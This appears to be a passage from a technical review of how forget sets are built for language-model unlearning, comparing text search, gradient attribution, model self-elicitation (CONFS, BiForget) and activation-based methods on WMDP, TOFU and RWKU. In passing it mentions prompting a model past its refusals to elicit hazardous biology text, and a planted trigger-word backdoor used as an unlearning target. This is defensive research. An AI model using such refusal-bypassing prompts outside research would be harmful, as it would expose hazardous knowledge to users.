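With identical BM25 forget sets, SimNPO removed about a tenth of the requested windows and UNDIAL removed nearly all of them. UNDIAL made two passes through the data and SimNPO made one, so the objective may not be the only reason for the difference. The amount a single algorithm removes is therefore not enough to judge a forget set. With the evaluation-aware sets, average accuracy on the six tests of other abilities fell by 5.1 points under SimNPO and rose by 0.1 under UNDIAL.

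However, none of these combinations was selective. Whenever the requested works became almost impossible to extract, most of the other works did too. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the text that works share with each other. Another possible reason is that the retain set was always 1,646 passages of Wikipedia text, which did little to preserve the recitation of other songs. CUT damaged knowledge of ordinary virology on WMDP for a similar reason. The researchers kept the retain set fixed to isolate the effect of the forget set, so their experiment can't show how much a better retain set would help.

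### Why shared text is an imperfect guide

Searching for matching text can miss documents that support an output. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch and collected 50-token passages that each model could complete word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models on the rest. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages.

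For every surviving passage they looked up, the researchers found near-duplicates in the training data that the exact search had missed. A much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text sharing even five consecutive tokens with a passage, cut the share of passages that survived to about 1%. Those were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. So the failure of exact matching looks mostly like ordinary undercoverage, and a wider search fixes most of it. But a filter that strict also deletes a lot of text unrelated to the target, as do the keyword filters that developers apply to pretraining data.

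Some outputs have no supporting document in the training data. Jha and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-32B gave high probabilities to parts of "Drive", another song by The Weeknd, although both models predate it. The chorus is so repetitive that a model can predict the continuation from the prompt alone.

A search can also return documents that state the right thing but did little to teach it to the model. Training data attribution tries to find the influential documents instead. A typical method computes the gradient for a document, which is the direction in which training on it would move the model's weights, and compares it with the gradient for the output in question:

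$$\tau(d,q)=\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(d)$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which training reduces, on the output $q$ or the document $d$. $H$ is a matrix of second derivatives that corrects for the curvature of the loss. A high score means training on the document should make the output more likely.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared the two approaches on an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training data. BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact. Its top ten results included at least one such passage for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for their attribution method. But when they gave the model one extra training step on a retrieved passage, the probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 0.83% for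 BM25's passages and 2.11% for the attribution method's. Many influential passages only hint at the fact. For example, a passage reporting that a man was born in Amsterdam suggests that his native language is Dutch. Passages that state a fact and passages that influence the model overlapped more in larger models. However, the extra training step measures what a passage adds to a finished model, which could differ from what the model would lose without that passage.

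Attribution isn't yet a dependable replacement for text search. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts so that they knew which documents were responsible for each answer. The well-known attribution method TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but less than 10% when 50 did. This matters for forget sets because a famous song or a field of biology appears in far more than 50 documents. BM25, a text search method, did well throughout, but the invented facts were easy to search for because they had distinctive names. Yu and colleagues raised attribution recall by 35 to 72 percentage points by using a different loss and focusing on the few highest-scoring tokens in each document.

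Whether attribution or BM25 works better seems to depend on how much wording the documents share with the output. In *DATE-LM* (2025), attribution methods beat BM25 after the researchers broke the overlap in wording between question and source. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested grammar as well as facts. BM25 found all the planted training sentences about reflexives (words like "herself"), while attribution found at most 30%. The best attribution method did better than BM25 on most of the other material.

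Even a perfect search can return only documents that are in the collection. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) therefore distinguishes the "real" forget set, made of exact training examples, from an "ideal" one that also contains paraphrases and logical consequences of the same information. Text written for unlearning can work better than the original, as in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), where a synthetic textbook about the Harry Potter novels produced better unlearning than excerpts from the novels. *Confess What You Know* (2026) describes a mismatch between what a user asks to remove and what the model has memorised. Eliciting the forget set from the model avoids this mismatch.

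### Small subsets of a forget set

Finding every document is hard, but Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* that an unlearning algorithm often doesn't need them all. (A coreset is a small subset that works about as well as the full set.) They ran RMU on Zephyr-7B with the full WMDP biology forget set and with random 5% samples of it. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 64.7% to 30.5% with the full set and to 28.0% with the samples. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, was about the same in both cases, at 57.5% and 56.7%. They found the same effect in cybersecurity, with a second unlearning algorithm, and on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter books. More sophisticated ways of choosing the 5% were hardly better than random selection.

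The smaller sets need more training. RMU normally passes through the forget set once, but a 1% sample took more than 70 passes to match the full set. Pal and colleagues also had a language model pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity from each sample, and unlearning on those words alone produced most of the effect. They suspect that the documents in these forget sets are highly correlated and that the removal task is easier than it looks.

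Unlearning on the 5% sample also removed knowledge covered by the other 95% of the documents, so an algorithm can clearly affect more than the exact texts it trains on. That gives some reason to hope that it would also remove knowledge in documents missing from the forget set. But a random 5% sample comes from the same sampling frame as the full set and has the same gaps. If the *Literary Digest* had counted a random 5% of its returned ballots, it would still have predicted a comfortable win for Landon. The close agreement between the sample and the full set shows that sampling error is small, but it isn't evidence about topics that the forget set never included. The WMDP questions can't settle whether unlearning reaches those topics either, since their writers drew on some of the same papers.

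Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, come closer to a real search. They hid 100 examples about the Harry Potter books among some 15,000 general instructions, and 200 WMDP biology questions among 20,000 medical ones, then trained models on the mixtures. Starting from 10 or 20 known examples, their gradient-based method found 43 to 47% of the remaining Harry Potter examples and 82 to 88% of the WMDP ones. A rival method found as few as 16% of the Harry Potter examples. But for any given unlearning algorithm, the average forgetting scores differed by at most 0.012 between search methods, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though they calculated the scores on all the hidden examples, including those the searches had missed.

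If a forgetting score barely changes when the search misses most of the target, a high score isn't evidence of a good search. It may also reflect general damage to the model. One algorithm got a perfect forgetting score with examples chosen by text similarity, but it averaged only about 0.2 on preserving the rest of the model. The choice of examples affected retention more than forgetting, and the new method usually had the best retention.

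A forget set can also contain a lot of irrelevant material with little effect on the score. In *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer with science fiction whenever an instruction began with a certain trigger word, then tried to remove that behavior. In one test, they replaced three quarters of a correct forget set with unrelated examples. After unlearning, the model's similarity to the unwanted replies was 0.081, compared with 0.084 for the fully correct set and 0.142 for randomly picked examples. A single fixed behavior is very uniform, so a few correct examples may be enough to represent it. Hazardous biology is much more varied, so this result probably doesn't carry over to it.

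Theoretical work on deleting data seems to contradict these findings because it studies a different procedure. *Distributional Unlearning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo, 2025) looks for the smallest set of examples whose deletion moves a dataset far from an unwanted domain while keeping it close to a wanted one. Its selection rule needs far fewer deletions than random removal. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, 2026) likewise argues that deleting a small random subset is often ineffective because the rest of the domain still influences the model. If a developer deletes 5% of the documents and retrains, the model still learns the subject from the other 95%. RMU and similar algorithms instead train the finished model against the 5%, and the effect spreads to the rest. Both papers also start from examples that somebody has already identified as unwanted, so they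 don't solve the curator's problem of finding those examples.

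## Comparing the forget set with what the model knows

All of these methods start from documents. A private person who wants a model to forget their details usually cannot access the training data or see what the model learned from it, so they can only list what they want removed. *Confess What You Know* uses the term "forget-set misalignment" for a gap between such a list and what the model actually knows.

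Suppose a woman asks a developer to remove her home address and the name of her school. The model has learned her address and her former employer, but not the name of her school. Her request omits the employer, so the model can still reveal it. The request also includes the school, so the unlearning algorithm will target a fact the model never learned.

If the target population is everything the model knows about her, leaving out the employer is undercoverage and including the school is overcoverage. The researchers call these failures "under unlearning" and "out-of-knowledge unlearning", and ran an experiment on each.

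### A controlled test on fictitious authors

The researchers needed a model whose knowledge of each target they could list in full. They used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Since these authors don't exist, a model can know about them only what it has been trained on.

The researchers chose 20 authors as targets, with 20 facts about each. For each author, they sorted 15 facts into three groups of five and set aside the other five, which the model never saw and nobody asked to remove.

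| Group | In the model's training? | In the request? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known and requested | Yes | Yes |
| Known but omitted | Yes | No |
| Never learned but requested | No | Yes |

They then trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters, on the ten known facts about each target and all 20 facts about each of the other 180 authors. Those 180 authors are not unlearning targets, so the facts about them show how much unlearning damages the model's other knowledge.

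The unlearning algorithm was gradient ascent. In one run, the forget set contained only the known and requested facts. In the other, it also contained facts the model had never learned, which made up half of the set.

### The gradient diagnostic

After unlearning, a model may do badly on a fact because the algorithm removed that fact or because the whole model got worse. To tell these causes apart, the researchers estimated how a step of unlearning on one dataset changes the model's loss on another.

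Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $\mathcal{L}_D(\theta)$ its average loss on a dataset $D$, which rises as the model gives the correct answers less probability. Let $g_D$ be the gradient of that loss. One step of gradient ascent on a forget set $F$, with step size $\eta$, changes the weights to

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g_F .$$

For a small step, the new loss on $D$ is roughly the old loss plus the slope times the distance moved (a first-order Taylor expansion):

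$$\mathcal{L}_D(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_D(\theta) + \langle g_D,\ \theta'-\theta\rangle .$$

Since $\theta'-\theta = \eta\, g_F$, the change in loss is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_F(D) \approx \eta\,\langle g_F, g_D\rangle .$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the products. Suppose a model had only two weights and the forget set's gradient was (3, 1). For a dataset with gradient (2, 0), the inner product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, so a step of size 0.01 raises the loss on that dataset by about 0.06. For a dataset with gradient (−1, 3), the inner product is zero and the loss stays about the same.

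Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, had already used this kind of inner product to compare unlearning algorithms. They found that gradient ascent harmed other knowledge about as much as it affected the target. *Confess What You Know* uses the same tool to compare forget sets.

The researchers computed two effects from the formula, both for the run that used only the known and requested facts. The targeted forgetting effect is the rise in loss on the requested facts minus the rise on the facts to keep:

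$$E_{\text{tf}} = \Delta\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{req}})-\Delta\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{keep}}) \approx \eta\big(\|g_{\text{req}}\|^2-\langle g_{\text{req}},g_{\text{keep}}\rangle\big)$$

The entity generalisation effect makes the same comparison for the omitted facts:

$$E_{\text{eg}} = \Delta\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{omit}})-\Delta\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{keep}}) \approx \eta\big(\langle g_{\text{req}},g_{\text{omit}}\rangle-\langle g_{\text{req}},g_{\text{keep}}\rangle\big)$$

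If unlearning some facts about an author also removed other facts about the same author, the second effect would be clearly positive. If it is near zero, unlearning affected the omitted facts no more than it affected facts about unrelated people.

The approximation holds only for a single small step. The researchers therefore recomputed it at every step and also measured the model's answers directly.

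### When the request omits known facts

During unlearning, the targeted forgetting effect rose sharply while the generalisation effect stayed near zero. The model's answers followed the same pattern. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer before unlearning and after 60 steps of each run.

| Facts | Before | Request omits known facts | Request also adds never-learned facts |
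| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but omitted | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About the other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

In the first run, the probability fell to 0.312 on the requested facts, 0.624 on the omitted facts about the same authors, and 0.658 on facts about authors whom nobody had asked to remove. Most of the 0.372 drop on the omitted facts was therefore general damage rather than removal spreading from the requested facts. Only about 0.035 of it was specific to the target authors.

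The request covered half of what the model knew about each target. A test written from the same request would give a score of 0.312, while the average score over all known facts was 0.468. The formula for coverage bias gives the same gap, 0.5 × (0.312 − 0.624) = −0.156.

Pal and colleagues found nearly the opposite on WMDP, where a random 5% of the biology papers worked about as well as the full set. They used RMU rather than gradient ascent, which may explain some of the difference. The material probably matters too, since papers in one field share vocabulary and findings, whereas an author's date of birth has nothing to do with their father's job. Unlearning therefore seems to spread further beyond a forget set when the missing items are closely related to the included ones.

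The drop to 0.658 may also exaggerate the general damage a developer would see in practice. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* found that knowledge of fictitious people, added to a finished model, was easier to damage than knowledge of celebrities from the model's original training. Results on real authors in *Confess What You Know* fit this. After the first run, a score for how much of the correct answer the model reproduced had fallen from 0.886 to 0.776 for real authors, and from 0.991 to 0.640 for the fictitious authors it was meant to remember.

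### When the request includes facts the model never learned

Adding the never-learned facts lowered the probability of the facts to keep, which were about other authors, to 0.412, but the requested facts ended up about where they had in the first run. After 48 steps, the requested facts were at 0.327 in the first run and 0.350 in the second, while the facts to keep were already at 0.669 and 0.435. The larger drop in the facts to keep therefore wasn't simply a result of the second run removing more of the requested facts.

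The formula shows where the extra damage came from. Because the loss on the forget set is an average, its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients for the two kinds of facts:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_F(D_{\text{keep}}) \approx \eta\,\frac{|D_{\text{req}}|}{|F|}\langle g_{\text{req}},g_{\text{keep}}\rangle+\eta\,\frac{|D_{\text{new}}|}{|F|}\langle g_{\text{new}},g_{\text{keep}}\rangle$$

$D_{\text{new}}$ holds the never-learned facts, and here both fractions are one half. The never-learned facts caused most of the damage, because their inner product was much larger than the other throughout the run. The researchers suggest that the model has no specific memory of these facts for the gradient to act on, so the gradient overlaps broadly with the one for everything else the model knows about authors.

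Gradient ascent itself probably makes this worse. For each token of an answer, the gradient of the log-probability is

$$\nabla_\theta\log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p ,$$

so a token with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 2 and one with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 100. Wang and colleagues blame this weighting for much of the harm that gradient ascent does as it continues to push down tokens that are already improbable. The tokens that carry a never-learned fact are improbable from the start. When Wang and colleagues multiplied each token's term by a power of its probability, the damage to other knowledge became much smaller relative to the removal.

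*Confess What You Know* attributes both failures to the forget set rather than to a particular algorithm. But its controlled test used only gradient ascent, and an algorithm with a different weighting might handle the same overcoverage better. The size of the damage also depends on the measure. In the model's generated text, the overlap with correct answers about the other authors was 0.640 after the first run and 0.609 after the second, a much smaller difference than in probability.

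Irrelevant items in a forget set change the model, whereas a name wrongly included in a survey list distorts the average without affecting the people who belong on the list. A forgetting score can fail to reflect this side effect. When Liu, Lin and colleagues filled most of a forget set with unrelated examples, the score barely changed.

### Building a forget set from the model's answers

The researchers' solution is to ask the model what it knows. Their five-step procedure, CONFS (short for "confession to forget set"), needs only a person's name and access to the model. It counts a fact as memorised if the model consistently states it when asked.

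1. The target model gets the person's name and a request to recall everything it remembers about them. The procedure repeats this five times, with some randomness in the answers.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrites each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, and splits any claim that contains several facts. For example, it would split a claim about someone's degree into the university, the qualification and the subject.
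3. GPT-4o picks out objects that have details of their own, and the procedure asks the target model about one detail of each. If the model has named a book, the next request might be for the year of publication. The model gives a value or replies that it doesn't know.
4. GPT-4o turns each fact into a question, or into two questions if the previous step added a detail.
5. The target model answers every question five more times. A separate classifier estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts the original one, and the question stays in the forget set only if the average is below 0.7.

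The procedure takes about four minutes per author. GPT-4o only reorganises the target model's output, and small open models can do this almost as well.

The researchers compared CONFS with two other ways of getting a forget set from a model. In free recall, they prompted the model once for as many questions and answers about the person as it could produce, and did not check them afterwards. The other method comes from Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), whose *RWKU* is a benchmark for removing knowledge of 200 famous people when no forget set is available. They had the model write passages about each person and then made it unlearn those passages.

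Jin and colleagues also tried passages from Wikipedia. On Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, gradient ascent on the model's own text lowered the score on questions about the targets from 47.4 to 14.3, while gradient ascent on the Wikipedia text lowered it only to 37.9. They suggest that the model's own text is closer to what it remembers and that Wikipedia contains a lot of irrelevant material. However, using the model's own text also did more harm to knowledge of related people and things, lowering that score from 61.4 to 51.7, compared with 59.2 for Wikipedia.

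Unlearning on self-written text barely changed LLaMA3-8B's loss on a separate set of passages about the targets, which went from 227 to 259, while unlearning on the Wikipedia text raised it to 1,641. After unlearning on self-written text, a membership inference attack could therefore still detect such passages, even though the model answered far fewer questions about the person.

### How closely the forget sets match

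The researchers next built forget sets for 20 TOFU authors, this time with a model trained on all 20 facts about each author. This gave them a complete list of 400 facts to compare with each forget set. GPT-4o judged whether two items stated the same fact. In the table, a low figure in the third column means undercoverage, and a low figure in the last column means overcoverage.

| Forget set | Items | Share of the 400 facts included | Share of items that match one of the 400 |
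| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The benchmark's own | 400 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Free recall | 392 | 17.7% | 9.4% |
| RWKU-style | 4,000 | 15.8% | 25.8% |
| CONFS, first answers only | 634 | 34.5% | 17.8% |
| CONFS, with questions about details | 757 | 37.5% | 22.7% |
| CONFS, with details and consistency check | 300 | 37.8% | 43.0% |

(The benchmark's own set misses 100% because the judge makes some mistakes.)

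A bigger forget set was not a better one. The RWKU-style set was more than 13 times the size of the final CONFS set but included fewer than half as many of the facts. Many of its items were broad requests, such as to discuss how an author's style had developed, and a model can answer those at length without knowing anything about the author. In CONFS, the consistency check removed 60% of the questions and lost almost none of the real facts. (The share of facts included even rose slightly, which must be noise, because deleting questions can't add facts.)

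Even so, the model had never learned most of the facts in the CONFS forget set. In a separate count, 54% of them were not among the training facts, compared with 68% for the RWKU-style set and 91% for free recall. The sets with a larger share of these facts also did more damage. The loss on the facts to keep started at 0.45 and rose by 0.11 with CONFS, 0.31 with the RWKU-style set and 3.53 with free recall. The generalisation effect was close to zero for all three sets, so none of them made up for the facts they had missed.

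The matching rule was strict, so these figures make CONFS look somewhat worse than it was. One training answer gave the author Rajeev Majumdar's birthplace as Dhaka, Bangladesh. CONFS had one question with the answer "Dhaka" and another with the answer "Bangladesh", but the judge accepted neither as a match. CONFS contained at least part of the answer for more than half of the facts the judge counted as missing. The same rule may have inflated the 54%.

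The 54% also depends on what counts as knowledge. If a model repeats the same false claim about someone every time, CONFS keeps that claim, because users would keep seeing it. The model has memorised the claim under the procedure's definition, but the count against the training facts treats it as never learned. Unlearning such a claim may do less harm than unlearning the never-learned facts in the controlled test, since the model gives the claim a high probability. The researchers didn't test the two kinds separately.

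### Effects on the unlearned models

A forget set that matches the model's knowledge should lead to better unlearning, and the researchers tested this with several algorithms. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set. Negative preference optimisation is a preference-based algorithm that needs only the unwanted answers. Each cell of the table shows the average probability of the correct answer, first for the authors to forget, where it should be low, and then for the authors to keep, where it should be high. Both were about 0.99 before unlearning.

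| Forget set | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | Negative preference optimisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The benchmark's own | 0.303 / 0.331 | 0.448 / 0.843 | 0.318 / 0.353 |
| Free recall | 0.540 / 0.527 | 0.716 / 0.759 | 0.562 / 0.454 |
| RWKU-style | 0.385 / 0.368 | 0.633 / 0.768 | 0.634 / 0.580 |
| CONFS without questions about details | 0.409 / 0.517 | 0.604 / 0.860 | 0.534 / 0.586 |
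| CONFS without consistency check | 0.364 / 0.589 | 0.556 / 0.892 | 0.359 / 0.499 |
| CONFS | 0.372 / 0.621 | 0.521 / 0.781 | 0.443 / 0.681 |

CONFS beat free recall and the RWKU-style set under all three algorithms, both in removing knowledge of the target authors and in keeping knowledge of the others. The researchers treat the benchmark's own forget set as the gold standard that the other methods should approach. But with gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, that set damaged knowledge of the authors to keep almost as much as knowledge of the targets, so coming close to its results isn't obviously good. CONFS removed less of the target knowledge than the benchmark's set did, but kept far more of the rest.

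The paper doesn't explain why an almost perfectly matched forget set did so poorly. That set had 400 items with full-sentence answers, while CONFS had 300 with short answers, so it may have changed the model more. Under gradient difference, which used a retain set to limit the damage, the benchmark's own set gave lower probabilities than CONFS on the targets and higher ones on the authors the model was meant to remember.

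Leaving out the questions about details made the removal weaker under every algorithm. The consistency check helped preserve knowledge about the other authors under gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, but under gradient difference the model kept more of that knowledge without the check (0.892 compared with 0.781). Models trained to say that they didn't know the answer gave almost no correct answers about any of the authors, whichever forget set the researchers used.

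CONFS had a much smaller advantage with real people. For the first ten celebrities in the benchmark by Jin and colleagues, gradient ascent lowered the score on questions about the target from 0.521 to 0.065 with the RWKU-style set and to 0.060 with CONFS. Scores on neighbouring knowledge were 0.347 and 0.354. Negative preference optimisation gave a target score of 0.080 with either set. The choice of set made a large difference only when the model was trained to refuse. The target score was then 0.525 with the RWKU-style set and 0.368 with CONFS, but CONFS did more harm to neighbouring knowledge. The researchers write that CONFS "consistently outperforms" the older method on these celebrities, but gaps of 0.005 over ten people are weak evidence of that.

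One possible reason is that a model knows so much about a celebrity that even text generated from a loose prompt contains many real facts. If so, constructing the forget set carefully would matter more for lesser-known people, who are also more likely to ask for private details to be removed.

The researchers also tested the image-and-text model LLaVA-1.5-7B on CLEAR, a version of the benchmark with pictures of the fictitious authors. These results are hard to interpret because the variation between runs was often as large as the differences between forget sets.

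### How much repeated questioning misses

The sampling frame of any method that questions the model is limited to the answers its prompts can produce. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* shows how quickly the returns from more prompting diminish. The researchers had a model write questions about fictitious authors and scored how well the resulting forget set matched the full list of facts. Ten questions took one round of prompting and scored 0.209, thirty took about 17 rounds and scored 0.366, and forty took about 36 rounds and scored 0.415.

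They also tested the effect of how well the forget set matches what the model knows separately from the effect of the set's size. When they kept the set at 20 questions and replaced some with true facts from the list, removal improved for most algorithms and the rest of the model was about as good as before. When they instead added more of the model's own questions, removal improved, but most algorithms did more damage to the rest of the model.

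Ecologists have a similar problem when they try to estimate how many species live in a forest after catching only some of them. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, apply their methods to language models. They ask a model the same thing many times (to name mathematical theorems, for instance), discard invalid answers and count how many theorems came up once, twice, three times and so on. If many came up only once, there are probably many more that haven't come up yet. With $n_s$ for the number of items seen exactly $s$ times, a simple estimate of how many new ones would appear if the number of queries doubled is

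$$n_1-n_2+n_3-n_4+\cdots$$

For example, if 300 theorems appeared once, 100 twice and 40 three times, and none appeared more often, the estimate is 300 − 100 + 40 = 240 new theorems. Li and colleagues use a smoothed version of this formula, which is more stable when extrapolating further. A version of GPT-4o named 702 theorems in 30,000 queries, and Li and colleagues estimate that it could name 1,189. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 named 1,777 diseases, or 23% of an estimated 7,564.

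Li and colleagues tested their estimates by hiding part of the answers and predicting the rest. The estimates were accurate for up to three times as many further queries. Their totals assume a hundred times as many, so the totals are much less certain. The method also measures only whether a model can name a theorem, not whether it understands the theorem, and Li and colleagues didn't apply it to forget sets.

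A model may know some facts that it never states, however often someone asks. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found in *Inside-Out* that for 9% of their questions, the model never gave the right answer in 1,000 attempts, even though a classifier trained on its activations ranked that answer first. CONFS would miss such a fact. The fact poses little risk in ordinary use, but missing it matters if the goal is to remove the knowledge from the model.

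### From people to whole subjects

CONFS works on facts about people that can be written as a subject, a relation and an object. The researchers say that long narratives, procedures and knowledge that depends on context would need a different approach. They tested only models from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters. None of their experiments involved dangerous skills, and it isn't clear how to split the ability to carry out a laboratory procedure into single facts, or how to check for it by asking the same question five times.

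BiForget, the procedure in *From Domains to Instances*, is the closest attempt to cover a whole subject. The target model lists topics within the subject, then writes text and questions about them. The procedure uses further prompts to try to get around the model's refusals, and it also keeps questions and answers to which the model assigns an unusually high probability. It stops when new samples add little variety.

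The researchers applied the unlearning algorithm RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using either BiForget's text or the official WMDP documents. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 71.1% to 26.5% with BiForget and to 28.4% with the official set, which was more than twice as large. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 62.7% with BiForget and to 59.1% with the official set. With another algorithm, ELM, BiForget again removed slightly more biology knowledge, but it damaged general knowledge more (57.3% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for the official set).

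The BiForget tests also cast doubt on the synthetic textbooks in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*. Other language models write these textbooks from only the subject's name, without using the target model. A forget set of this kind lowered biology accuracy to 33.0% with RMU but only to 60.2% with ELM, while the official documents lowered it to 32.2% with ELM. Each group found that its own method did well, and the result clearly depends on the algorithm.

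BiForget did worse in cybersecurity. Accuracy fell from 47.2% to 28.6% with RMU and 33.9% with ELM, compared with 26.3% and 27.1% using the official documents. The researchers blame the model's weaker knowledge of the subject, which made its text less faithful. BiForget's stopping rule can't detect this problem, because a model can run out of new things to write long before it has covered a subject, and some of what it writes may be wrong.

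## Using the model's internal representations to choose data

Several researchers now use a model's activations to choose data, because the model may encode facts that never appear in its output. They hope to find parts of a concept that prompts and document searches miss.

### How a model represents a concept

At each layer, a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers. It represents a concept such as virology if some pattern in those numbers reliably accompanies the concept, so there is no single entry for virology that someone could look up. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) reviews work in which a contrast such as male and female corresponds to a direction in the space these numbers define, and a category corresponds to a shape with one member of the category at each corner.

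Linear probes, which Li, Pan and colleagues used on WMDP, can show that information about a concept is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Causal tracing tests use more directly. Researchers run the model on a prompt such as "The capital of Italy is", then run it again on a corrupted version of the prompt that makes it get the answer wrong. They copy activations from the first run into the second, a few at a time. If copying one layer's activations restores the answer "Rome", that layer probably helps to recall the fact.

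A sparse autoencoder doesn't start from a chosen concept. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and describes each activation vector $x$ with only a few of them:

$$z=\sigma(xW),\qquad \hat x=zW^{\top},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The entries of $z$ are the strengths of the features, and $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. The first part of the loss penalizes errors in the reconstruction $\hat x$, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Some autoencoders instead keep only the few strongest features. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a public collection of autoencoders for the Qwen models, uses at most 50 or 100 of about 64,000 features to describe each vector of 4,096 numbers in an 8-billion-parameter model.

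These features need not match human categories, and a single human concept can correspond to many features. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, looked for features related to harmful requests. One responded to questions about robbery and burglary, and another to questions about cheating in exams. A third, which they set aside as irrelevant, responded only to the word "According".

### Generating examples from activations

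Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny proposes to expand a forget set by tracing activations. The developer starts with a small seed set, such as passages from the Harry Potter books, and uses causal tracing to find the neurons and layers most responsible for the model's output on that subject. The developer then gives the model random partial prompts while stimulating their activations, so that it generates new text on the subject. Two filters remove text whose embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) is too far from the seed set and text with high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns it low probability.

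The final step is to choose a small subset of the results. Let $Z_x$ stand for the activations that matter for example $x$, with 1 for present and 0 for removed, and let $Y=1$ mean that the model gives the relevant output. Each example gets two scores:

$$PN(x)=P\big(Y(Z_x{=}0)=0\mid Z_x{=}1,\,Y{=}1\big)$$

$$PS(x)=P\big(Y(Z_x{=}1)=1\mid Z_x{=}0,\,Y{=}0\big)$$

The first is the probability that removing the activations would make the output disappear, and the second is the probability that adding them would make it appear. A greedy algorithm then picks examples one at a time. If the combined score has diminishing returns, the algorithm is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score for a set of that size. But this guarantee covers only the choice among the generated candidates, which may not include every expression of the concept.

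All of this is a plan from the dissertation's chapter on future directions. The dissertation's unlearning experiments remove individual images or whole classes from image classifiers. Other researchers have tested some parts of the plan separately. For example, *Qwen-Scope* activated a feature for classical Chinese while a model continued a modern story, and the style became classical. But steering one story is much easier than producing a wide range of text about a subject.

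The distance filter could also work against the purpose of the procedure, because a strict limit would discard unusual expressions of the concept, the ones a seed set is most likely to lack. A loose limit would let in unrelated text, and the plan doesn't explain how to set the limit.

Li, Wu and colleagues have tested a similar idea, although they used it to teach models rather than to make them unlearn. Their method, FAC Synthesis, compares a small seed dataset with a larger "anchor" dataset for the same task. It lists the task-related features that at least one example in each dataset activates, and finds the ones that the seed lacks:

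$$F_{\text{miss}}=F_{\text{anchor}}\setminus F_{\text{seed}}$$

For each missing feature, a language model writes several texts from a short description of the feature. The method picks one text that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, and gives both to the language model as a guide for writing new texts. It keeps only the new texts that activate the feature strongly enough.

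In a test on detecting toxic requests, training on these texts raised a model's score (the area under its precision-recall curve) from 39.0% to 62.6%. The full human-annotated dataset gave 49.6%, and the best rival method gave 58.8%. The score rose steadily as the researchers included more of the missing features (in survey terms, widening the frame), while writing extra texts for the same features (drawing a larger sample) helped only a little.

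This is encouraging for finding gaps in a dataset, but text that helps a model learn a task may not be the right text for unlearning it. A feature also counts as present if a single example activates it, so a dataset can cover every feature and still have very few examples of some. Li, Wu and colleagues warn that features from one layer may not be enough for complex reasoning, which depends on many layers.

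One of their results also weakens the case for using features from the model that a developer wants to change. When they trained Qwen2-7B, features from Llama-3.1-8B gave results 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points better than Qwen's own features did. They take this as evidence that different models share many features. If so, a developer could use another model to find much of what a dataset lacks, though this wouldn't reveal knowledge that only the target model has.

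For unlearning itself, the closest tested method is BiForget, from *From Domains to Instances*. It uses a separate model's embeddings to judge the variety of the text, and doesn't trace the target model's activations. The paper also uses embeddings to compare whole forget sets. It measures relevance as the distance between a set's texts and the name of the subject on a two-dimensional map, where a smaller distance should be better. The table compares these measures for biology with accuracy on WMDP questions after unlearning. Accuracy was 71.1% before unlearning.

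| Forget set | Distance from subject | Variety | Accuracy after RMU | Accuracy after ELM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official WMDP documents | 44.4 | 0.137 | 28.4% | 32.2% |
| Synthetic textbook | 29.7 | 0.153 | 33.0% | 60.2% |
| Keyword-based | 44.1 | 0.181 | 70.4% | 65.5% |
| Filter-based | 37.0 | 0.337 | 55.8% | 68.8% |
| BiForget | 19.9 | 0.363 | 26.5% | 29.3% |

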